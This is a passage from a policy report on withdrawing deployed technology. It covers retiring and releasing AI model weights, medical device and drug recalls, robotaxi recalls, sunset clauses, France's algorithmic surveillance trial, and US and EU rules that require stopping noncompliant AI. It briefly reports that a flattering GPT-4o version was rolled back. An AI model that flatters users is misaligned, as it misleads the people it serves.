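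An organisation that can easily replace one model with another may still be unable to stop using AI for the task. If a welfare office's software moves from an old model to a new one, the office still scores the same households, so people who object to the scoring gain nothing.

### Released weights

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it still had the model. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that developers rarely delete a model when they retire it, and that at least one keeps its old models in storage. Retiring a hosted model is therefore one of the easiest withdrawals to reverse.

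Some GPT-4o campaigners want OpenAI to give up this control. They are asking for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal from 7 October 2026 that OpenAI publish the weights but keep its training data and methods private. The request is becoming urgent for the campaigners because GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

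A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. It can take down its own download page and ask everyone to delete their copies. But if 10,000 people have the model and 99% of them comply, 100 people still have it, and any one of them can put it back online. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then removed them within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already copied the model uploaded it again.

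Developers are just as limited in repairing a model that people run on their own computers. When OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, the change reached everyone who used the model in ChatGPT. If they had been running that version themselves, OpenAI could only have offered them a better one and hoped they would install it.

The case for releasing weights is that it protects users from the developer. People who had GPT-4o's weights could keep using it whatever OpenAI decided, and a military that ran its own copy of a model would not have to worry about the supplier switching it off. Organisations that run a released model can also still stop using it. A welfare office, for example, can delete its own copy, though it cannot make anyone else do the same.

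How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. An old model may add very little if better ones are freely available, which is a reasonable argument for publishing GPT-4o's weights now rather than in 2024. But the developer has to judge this before the release, because it cannot withdraw the weights in response to what it learns later. Arrow and Fisher's argument for preserving a wild valley applies here, because OpenAI can keep the weights private this year and still publish them next year, but it cannot make them private again once they are published.

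## Recalls of medical devices, medicines and vehicles

Unlike developers of downloaded models, makers of cars and medical devices regularly correct or take back products they have already sold. Most of these recalls cause little political trouble, which suggests that people don't resist every attempt to interfere with something they already have. This is partly because of the recall procedure and partly because a recall usually takes very little away.

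### How a recall works

Suppose a company sells American hospitals an AI program that checks chest scans for collapsed lungs, and the program misses cases on one brand of scanner. The recall would go roughly like this.

1. The company learns of the fault, often from a hospital. It generally has 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one.
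2. It investigates and decides whether the program breaks the law, for example because it does not perform as its label promises.
3. It writes to every hospital that has the program, explaining the risk and what to do. If the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, it must report this step to the FDA within ten working days.
4. It corrects the program or removes it, normally at its own expense.
5. The FDA grades the recall by how dangerous the fault is, and closes the case once the company has dealt with it.

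The company makes most of these decisions itself. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that the FDA can order a recall if the manufacturer neglects to start one, but rarely does. They also quote the legal definition of a recall, which includes both removals and corrections. Asking hospitals to delete the program would therefore count as a recall, and so would sending them a version that works with the scanner.

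Vehicle recalls follow a similar pattern, with a firmer rule about who pays. A manufacturer that finds a defect creating an unreasonable risk to safety has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It must then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, generally without charging the owner. NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation, but manufacturers usually agree to one first.

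Drug companies recall contaminated batches in much the same way. But when a medicine turns out not to work, there is no good batch to send instead. The regulator has to cancel its approval, and patients who believe the medicine helps them may fight to keep it.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, in 109 events.

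Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance. That is about twice the share found earlier for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k), which does not require a company to test a device on patients before selling it. Still, about 97% of the AI devices got through their first year without a recall. The comparison may exaggerate the difference between AI devices and others, because many AI devices were new, and one cleared in late 2023 could only have had an early recall by November 2024.

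Lee and colleagues also compared devices with and without clinical validation, meaning a reported test on patients or their past records. After they adjusted for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too fast. Another possibility is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

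A second study found a weaker link between missing evidence and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for devices without one. But in a statistical model that accounted for other device features, missing information about such a study was associated with only a 39% higher risk of recall, with an uncertainty range from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. Devices that came to market with little evidence probably need recalling more often, but the size of the difference is not yet known.

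Few of the devices that Ren and colleagues studied had formally left the market. Corrections can be slow. In the 2025 study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open in November 2024, 20 of them after more than three years. Neither study counts any software corrections that a company made in an ordinary update without calling it a recall. This could be one reason Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of only 2.1% for stand-alone software, compared with 12.1% for software combined with hardware.

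In one well-known case, a medical model was repaired without a recall. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not cleared it as a device and few outsiders had tested it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they chose, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It would have flagged 18% of patients, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

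Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records first. Repairing the model was reasonable if the new version worked, since an early warning of sepsis can save a life. But no regulator set a deadline for the repair or checked the result, so each hospital had to judge for itself whether the new version was good enough to keep.

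### Medicines that failed their later trials

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a medicine for a serious disease based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, if the company agrees to run a confirmatory trial of whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval. Everyone involved therefore knows from the start that the approval is provisional, and the British survey on rationing suggests that people accept withdrawal more readily on such terms. Companies usually give way. In *Accelerated Removal*, Gaffney (2024) lists 15 withdrawals to which the company consented and identifies only three that a company fought to the end.

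The first of the three concerned Avastin, a best-selling cancer drug made by Roche. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, although its advisory committee had voted 5 to 4 against. In the trial behind the approval, adding Avastin to chemotherapy increased the median time before the cancer worsened by 5.5 months, but did not significantly extend survival. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) reported a gain of only 0.9 to 2.9 months in the two confirmatory trials. Patients again lived no longer, and Avastin caused the deaths of about 1% of patients in the breast cancer trials.

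Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, suggested that the first result might have been a "random high", because researchers had stopped that trial early. Similarly, if a welfare office pilots five scoring tools and buys the one with the best results, that tool will probably do somewhat worse in use, because the best result in a pilot usually reflects luck as well as quality.

At a two-day hearing in June 2011, a panel of six experts voted unanimously in favor of withdrawing Avastin. *FDA panel* (Perrone, 2011) describes patients shouting at the experts after the vote. One of the patients, Christi Turnage, had been on the drug for more than two years with no detectable cancer. A man whose wife took it told the panel members that they were each personally responsible for the consequences of their votes. Roche, which stood to lose up to $1 billion in revenue, had lobbied the FDA and Congress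 for the hearing.

Pazdur accepted that Avastin might help some patients, but nobody could predict which ones. That gives the drug's supporters an advantage at a public hearing, because a woman who has done well on it can testify, while the family of a woman who died of a haemorrhage may never learn whether the drug or the cancer killed her.

The FDA withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer on 18 November 2011 (Karst 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Patients lost less than they had feared, because Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers and doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. California Healthline reported in *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, would keep paying for the drug while reviewing its policy.

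Makena took longer to remove. The FDA approved it in 2011 for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first trial, and found no significant effect on premature births or the babies' health. The manufacturer, Covis, argued that these women were at lower risk than those in the first trial, and proposed to keep selling Makena for a high-risk group while it ran another study. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, noted that the evidence for this group came from only 87 of the 1,708 women.

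Covis had allies with no obvious stake in its sales. Premature birth is especially common among Black women in the United States, and a speaker for the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance objected that the FDA was relying on a trial of mostly white women in Europe. This was a serious objection, but Witten found no sign in either trial that the drug worked better for Black women. She also thought keeping an ineffective drug on sale might discourage companies from developing one that worked.

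The two sides also disagreed about how to get better evidence. Covis said a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on the market. The committee's patient representative thought it would be harder, because if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it instead of joining a trial in which she might receive a placebo. If most patients would do the same, deploying a product makes it harder to learn whether it should be withdrawn.

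The committee voted 14 to 1 for removal in October 2022, although several members said the evidence did not prove Makena ineffective. They thought the company had to show that the drug worked. One member abstained from an earlier vote on effectiveness because nobody had shown that Makena did not work. If the FDA had taken that view, the drug would probably still be on sale. According to Fortune (2023), Covis gave in to pressure from the FDA in the final months. The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions on 6 April 2023.

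### How long withdrawal takes

In December 2022 Congress changed the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, explain that the old law specified little beyond an informal hearing for the company. Under the new law, the company gets a written explanation, a chance to appeal and a meeting with the FDA's commissioner or a stand-in, and the public can comment. The company can demand an advisory committee only if none has already considered the matter. The reform also gave the FDA more power to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, and required companies to report on the trials' progress every six months, according to *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*.

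Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first to go through the new procedure. The table compares it with the two earlier cases, using dates from Gaffney, Karst and Pazdur.

| Drug | Failed trial reported | FDA proposed withdrawal | Approval withdrawn | Months from trial to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | November 2009 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 24 |
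| Makena | March 2019 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 49 |
| Pepaxto | May 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 33 |

Gaffney contrasts the 232 days from proposal to withdrawal for Pepaxto with 914 days for Makena. The improvement looks smaller when measured from the failed trial. By that measure, Pepaxto took nine months longer than Avastin had under the old rules, because the FDA waited 26 months to propose withdrawal. For part of that time, the company had offered to give up the approval, but it changed its mind. The reform set no deadline for either stage. One bill originally proposed to end an approval automatically after five years without a confirmed benefit, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, but Congress did not adopt that rule.

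Pepaxto was also an easier drug to withdraw. The trial suggested that it shortened lives, the proposal to withdraw it drew only four public comments, and the company did not sell the drug during the dispute. Covis sold Makena during its dispute, as the law allowed, so it and the makers of generic versions gained two and a half years of sales between the proposal and the withdrawal. Arkansas had also gained from delay during the lawsuit over its home-care algorithm.

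Gaffney also observes that the FDA took 207 days to approve Makena and more than four times as long to withdraw it. It is fairer, though, to compare withdrawal with refusal than with approval. The FDA had turned down an earlier application for Makena but later approved the drug. It also approved Avastin despite the committee's narrow vote against doing so, and Avastin kept its approval for 16 months after the committee voted 12 to 1 against it in July 2010.

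Withdrawing a drug's approval usually takes years. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 cancer uses that the FDA granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had confirmed 102 and withdrawn 31, and 34 were still pending. The withdrawn uses had lasted a median of 3.8 years. In *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 23 withdrawn approvals based on trials with no comparison group had lasted five years on average, and the longest had lasted ten. Withdrawal is rarer outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that the FDA had withdrawn only one of 57 uses for lack of evidence that it worked, and that withdrawal took more than 11 years.

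Late trials account for some of this. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) estimated that two public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs whose confirmatory trials were overdue. Delays have continued since the reform. In *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, Hilzenrath (2026) found that many of the studies the FDA had ordered were behind schedule.

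Doctors sometimes cut back on a drug before the FDA withdrew it. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* followed 4,342 patients with five kinds of cancer for which the FDA later withdrew drugs. Those drugs made up 35.5% of new treatments before the failed trials were published and 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. Use of Makena also fell by 45% after its failed trial, according to the company. Each doctor could stop prescribing a drug without anyone else's agreement. A welfare investigator usually can't decide alone to stop using a fraud score, so bad news about the tool may change nothing until the director acts.

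The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval for one group of patients and keep it for another. On 30 September 2026 it withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a trial had not shown longer survival. The drug's separate approval as a maintenance treatment was unaffected (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

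### Tesla, Cruise and the robotaxis

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because of a fault in Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had begun investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot ran into parked emergency vehicles, and thought the system did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update with more warnings and checks. Owners kept Autopilot and did not have to visit a garage.

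In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Drivers could easily reverse part of the fix.

California dealt much faster with Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct their software, but the recall did not restore the permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December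 2024.

California took 22 days to stop Cruise's cars, while NHTSA took 28 months to get a software update from Tesla. A likely reason is that Cruise needed a permit and Tesla did not. American car makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA had no permit to revoke and would have had to prove a defect. Cruise had also lost the regulator's trust, and suspending it inconvenienced few people, since its passengers could call another taxi. Switching off Autopilot would have taken a feature away from two million owners who had paid for it. The amount of harm does not explain the difference, since NHTSA linked misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, though Teslas had also driven vastly more miles.

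Later robotaxi recalls have mostly been repairs as well. In May 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, recalled 1,212 vehicles because they might hit gates and chains. It had already updated the whole fleet by the end of 2024, so the recall documented a repair made months earlier. Amazon's Zoox recalled 270 vehicles that month after a crash in Las Vegas. It had paused its driverless service while it prepared new software.

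Waymo issued another software recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that this had continued after an update in November. It asked Waymo to stay away from schools for the few hours each day when children were arriving and leaving, which would have protected them while the company found out whether its repair worked. Waymo kept operating, and the district could not force it to stop because it had not issued a permit that it could suspend.

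### What a government algorithm lacks

A company can recall a product without admitting that it should never have sold it. The law already defines what counts as a defect and who must report it, an outside regulator can step in, and the maker has a list of customers to notify. Customers usually end up with the same product in better working order, at no cost, so they have little reason to object.

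The welfare office's fraud-scoring tool has almost none of this. No law says how many wrongly stopped households would make it defective, and the office has no duty to report them to anyone. The office is also the judge of a tool that brings it money. The vendor may have delivered exactly what the contract described, in which case it has no reason to pay for a correction. Nor does it have to tell other cities what went wrong in this one, whereas a device maker must warn every hospital that has the faulty product. (The EU's AI Act does give regulators power to order the recall of some AI systems.)

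Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. For example, a legislature could set a maximum error rate for decisions that stop people's payments and require offices to report breaches to an outside body. Judging by medical devices, that would lead mainly to more repairs. The thousands of successful recalls are poor evidence that governments could end the use of a system as smoothly. Withdrawn medicines are a closer match, because patients lose access to something they believe is helping them. The disputed withdrawals took between two and four years, even with a regulator, a failed trial and a condition set in advance.

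A recall also assumes that the product has a legitimate purpose. Johnson and colleagues point out that repairing a system cannot satisfy critics who think it should not exist. In Arkansas, for example, a recall could have corrected the errors in the home-care algorithm, but the beneficiaries would still have wanted nurses to set their hours of care.

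## Rules that make a system expire or stop by default

A recall starts only when somebody finds a defect. Other rules stop a system on a set date, or when it fails to meet a standard, unless its supporters act to keep it. Chicago's mayor relied on this kind of default when he let the city's gunshot-detection contract lapse.

Suppose a committee, a council and a mayor decide the future of the welfare office's fraud-scoring tool, and each is as likely to favour it as to oppose it, whatever the others think. If the tool stays in use unless all three vote to end it, the chance that it ends is one in eight. If its authorisation expires unless all three vote to renew it, that chance is seven in eight, with the same odds of support from each.

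The outcomes of real votes are not random or independent of each other, and supporters who know the date can prepare for it. Sunset laws show how much of this theoretical advantage remains in practice.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends an authorisation on a set date unless somebody renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 American states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Texas has had one since 1977. Most agencies it covers will close on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, typically for another 12 years.

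In the Texas process described in the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), an agency first evaluates itself, then the commission's staff investigate and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to propose. If the legislature passes no bill to continue the agency, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

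Texas has completed 603 sunset reviews, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. Following these reviews, Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7%) and another 54 (9%) whose work was moved or merged elsewhere. The other 84% or so survived, though often with changes, as 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law.

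The commission produced these figures itself, and it has an interest in looking useful. The figures also have no comparison group of similar agencies without end dates, so some of the 42 might have closed anyway. But a few of the bodies under review, such as river authorities, could not have been abolished this way, so 7% slightly underestimates how often the threat was carried out.

In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, so nobody had to win a vote for abolition. But a separate law moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. A sunset clause attached to an organisation may therefore do little about the activity that critics object to. For the welfare office, the clause would have to cover the scoring of claims. Otherwise, the office could replace an expired tool with a similar one from another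 vendor.

Other states had less success. The Congressional Research Service calls their experience mixed, with some repealing their laws and others rewriting them, and Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* notes that few agencies closed. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests this happened because the first reviews eliminated the least valuable agencies and the remaining ones learned how to survive. The institute thinks sunset laws can still improve a state's economy if legislators design and enforce them credibly. It also distinguishes end dates for agencies from end dates for individual regulations. A rule for AI systems would be closer to an end date for a regulation.

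The main purpose of sunset laws may be to oversee agencies rather than close them. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) describes these laws as a tool that legislatures use to assert themselves against a dominant executive. An agency that needs a renewal has to answer questions it could otherwise ignore. That would help with algorithms such as Idaho's, whose owner kept the formula secret until a lawsuit forced its disclosure.

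Texas reviewers now have to ask whether an agency uses AI, how it oversees that use and how AI affects its ability to do its job. But these reviews follow a 12-year cycle, which is too slow for software. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted about 40 months in OpenAI's API, so an agency could adopt and replace three such models between reviews.

Frequent reviews of every system would be impractical. Texas plans to review an average of 22 agencies every two years. If each of the roughly 3,600 uses of AI in the American federal inventory needed renewal every two years, the government would have to conduct about 1,800 reviews a year, and most would become a formality. It makes more sense to reserve end dates for systems that could do serious harm.

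### France's video surveillance trial

A time-limited trial combines a sunset clause with a promise to learn something before the system expires. In May 2023 France authorised a trial of algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyses live camera feeds for events such as sudden crowd movements and alerts security staff. Parliament presented the trial as preparation for the 2024 Paris Olympics, but let it run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

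The end date worked at first. Supporters tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council ruled in April 2025 that the extension had nothing to do with that bill, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounted in a submission to the council. By then the original authorisation had expired. The government had to find another bill, and the trial did not regain a legal basis until early 2026.

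That bill concerned the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. It set a new end date of 31 December 2027, still two years too early for the Games. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) had proposed stopping a year earlier, but deputies rejected it.

Before 2027, the government put another extension into a broad law-and-order bill known as RIPOST, which also dealt with illegal raves, street racing and drug use. *Amendement N° CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026) proposed deleting the extension, and the National Assembly's law committee agreed in June. In July the government restored it through *Amendement N° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026). Parliament passed the bill on 21 July (RTL, *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants*, 2026), and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance*,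 2026).

The trial was planned to last 22 months. Its current end date is 31 December 2030, by which time it will have spanned more than seven and a half years, including the gap.

It has also expanded beyond the sports, cultural and recreational events that the 2023 law covered. The software may now monitor political events such as summits, as well as public buildings and places that the interior minister lists as particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Under the government's amendment, an authorisation lasts a month for an event and up to three months for a place facing an exceptional threat, and both are renewable. Where the threat is permanent, the software can stay for as long as the cameras have a permit. Officials must suspend an authorisation when its conditions no longer hold, but they also judge whether those conditions hold.

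La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls this a strategy of small steps that prevents a real public debate. The government says that testing the software in more places, more often, will provide better evidence for the final evaluation. This argument has some merit, since a few large events cannot show how the software performs in an ordinary railway station, and a Senate inquiry had recommended the wider scope.

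Supporters could use almost any result as a reason to continue. In a debate reported in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), a deputy quoted the official evaluation of the first trial, which found performance hard to judge, variable between uses and still uncertain for crowd movements. In an Assemblée nationale committee, one supporter of the extension said there had not been enough time before the 2024 Games. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale claimed that the trial had proved the software's operational value. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the green group, answered that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked, and proposed without success to keep the 2027 end date.

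If both good and unclear results justify extending a trial, only plainly bad results can end it. France set a date but no standard the software had to meet by then.

### Exit criteria fixed in advance

Conditional approval adds the missing standard, much as accelerated approval does for medicines. The standard should specify what to measure, who measures it and what happens if the result is unclear.

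Suppose the welfare office may keep its tool only if it is at least as accurate as the old tip-offs, under which 75% of the households investigated turned out to be honest. After a year, an independent auditor checks 100 of the tool's cases at random and finds 70 honest households. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, a range that includes 75%, so the audit doesn't establish whether the tool is better or worse than tip-offs. The office would keep the tool under a rule that ends it only when an audit shows that it is worse, but would lose it under a rule that continues it only when an audit shows that it is better. If an audit of 1,000 cases found the same share, the range would narrow to 67–73%, which is entirely below 75%, and the tool would pass under either rule.

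The second wording puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the tool and gives them a reason to pay for a proper audit. Under the first wording, the office benefits from collecting as little evidence as possible.

A poorly chosen criterion can still keep a bad system in use. If the tool investigates 2,000 households a year and 70% are honest, it passes, even though it cuts off 1,400 honest households, compared with 600 under tip-offs. The office could also improve its figures by counting more paperwork errors as fraud, much as Dutch officials treated a missing signature as grounds for taking back a family's whole benefit. The criterion should therefore limit the number of people harmed as well as the error rate, and the office should not define what counts as an error.

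A later council can always vote to relax the criterion. But its members would then have to vote openly to keep a tool that had failed their predecessors' test, which is harder to defend than ignoring a critical report. There is too little evidence from software to show how often this would be enough to get a tool withdrawn.

### The American duty to stop

A legal duty to stop applies whenever a system falls short, so it does not need an end date. The most extensive recent test of such a duty is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, April 2025). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI (roughly, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety). Agencies have to test such a system before use, assess and monitor its effects, train staff, provide fail-safes and let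 people appeal. They must pause or end the use of high-impact AI that does not comply, according to *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the risk management practices. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that an earlier memorandum had set a deadline of 1 December 2024. That memorandum included many of the same practices, so agencies had known about them for two years. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives the most informative ones.

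| Agency | Stopped | Kept, reclassified or waived |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment | Reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short (number not given) | Lists one high-impact use, which removes personal details from documents |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short (number not given) | Kept one high-impact use, with monitoring plans and an independent review unfinished |
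| State | Retired one pilot | Kept two high-impact uses with no information about appeals |
| Energy | None reported | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact and waived an independent review for another |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | Reclassified one use and kept another that did not yet meet every requirement |

The duty evidently stopped some systems. If the four uses at Veterans Affairs are additional to the 90 it kept, the department stopped about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. The deadline may also have led staff to run tests and set up appeals that they would otherwise have skipped, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean the rule failed. But the department filled in the compliance fields itself, so the inventory cannot show how good those tests were.

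The table also shows that an agency can comply more easily by changing a system's label from "high-impact" to "not high-impact". The agency then no longer has to meet the requirements and can keep using the system unchanged. Some of these changes were probably right. Both of the Energy Department's reclassified uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and a program that drafts emails may not make decisions about anyone. Still, an agency that would lose a useful tool should not be the only judge of whether the rule covers the tool.

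Guidance from a central agency can have the same effect across the whole government. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management wrote that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A tool that ranks applicants can determine who gets an interview, even if a person makes the final choice.

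Waivers are the official way to keep a system that does not meet the requirements. OMB allows one when a requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", and agencies must publish their waivers with reasons. Few agencies had issued waivers by April. The Energy Department's waiver covered a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

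The Department of Homeland Security had not published an updated inventory when FedScoop checked in April, and was still running Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents photograph people and match their faces against a database. A department directive that took effect in September allows its chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The directive says waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thought any competent officer could write a justification explaining away a conflict.

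A waiver without an end date lets a system keep running indefinitely, even though the rule was meant to stop it. A better rule would make each waiver lapse after, say, six months, so the officer would have to justify it again with new evidence.

Staff cuts will make this duty even harder to meet. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the minimum practices, so the department should stop using any high-impact system for which it can no longer provide that oversight. But the staff shortage also makes such a system harder to do without, and officials in that position are likely to ask for a weaker rule.

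### Recall and grandfathering in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets outside regulators stop an AI system. If a regulator finds that a risky system breaks the Act's requirements, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does nothing, the regulator can impose restrictions itself. It can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. "High-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits.

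The Act uses "withdrawal" to mean only keeping a product from reaching new buyers, and "recall" to mean taking it back from organisations that already have it or disabling it there. An order to withdraw a hiring tool would therefore leave it running at every company that had bought it.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duty to suspend a system and tell the supplier and the regulator if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk even when used as instructed. This duty is stronger than the American one in that it applies to private companies as well as government agencies. But nobody can say yet how well it works, because the rules for high-risk systems have not started to apply. The rules for uses such as hiring and benefits were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed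 the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

The EU's AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems introduced before its requirements for them take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer's older hiring tool may therefore never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and the Act's bans on certain practices apply to old systems too.

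Suppose two companies sell nearly identical hiring tools, and complying with the Act costs €500,000. If one launches in November 2027 and the other a month later, only the second has to pay. Any company that can launch before the deadline therefore has a reason to hurry, even if a few more months of testing would find serious faults. Postponing the rules for hiring tools gave companies 16 more months to launch without paying.

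The exemption can also discourage repair. Suppose the first company finds that its tool unfairly rejects older applicants. Redesigning it would cost €100,000 and bring in €300,000 from customers who want a fairer tool. Without the exemption, the company would gain €200,000 from the redesign. Under the exemption, the redesign counts as a significant change and triggers the €500,000 compliance cost, so the company would lose €300,000 by fixing its tool. The company may therefore prefer small adjustments that leave the fault in place.

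There are decent reasons for exempting old systems, but they support a longer deadline rather than a permanent exemption. Owners bought these systems under the earlier rules and may have built other work around them, and forcing every owner to comply on the same day could overwhelm the people who carry out the checks. Exemptions also make a law easier to pass, because existing owners have less reason to fight it. The Act gives public authorities time to adapt but does not let them keep an old system on easier terms forever.

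### The cost of expiry dates

The main objection to expiry dates is that they deter investment in useful systems. The system described earlier costs €6 million to set up and lasts five years, so it is worth buying if it brings in more than €1.2 million a year. If its authorisation ended after two years, with an even chance of renewal for the other three and no cost if it lapsed, the buyer could expect an average of three and a half years of use. The system would then have to bring in about €1.7 million a year. The buyer would therefore turn down a system worth €1.5 million a year, although it would have paid for itself over the full five years.

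With a 90% chance of renewal, the required benefit falls to about €1.28 million. An expiry date therefore deters investment much less than doubt about whether officials will renew. Criteria set in advance help here too, because a company that expects to meet them can invest with some confidence. A vendor facing an unpredictable vote would probably charge more in the first two years and spend less on maintenance.

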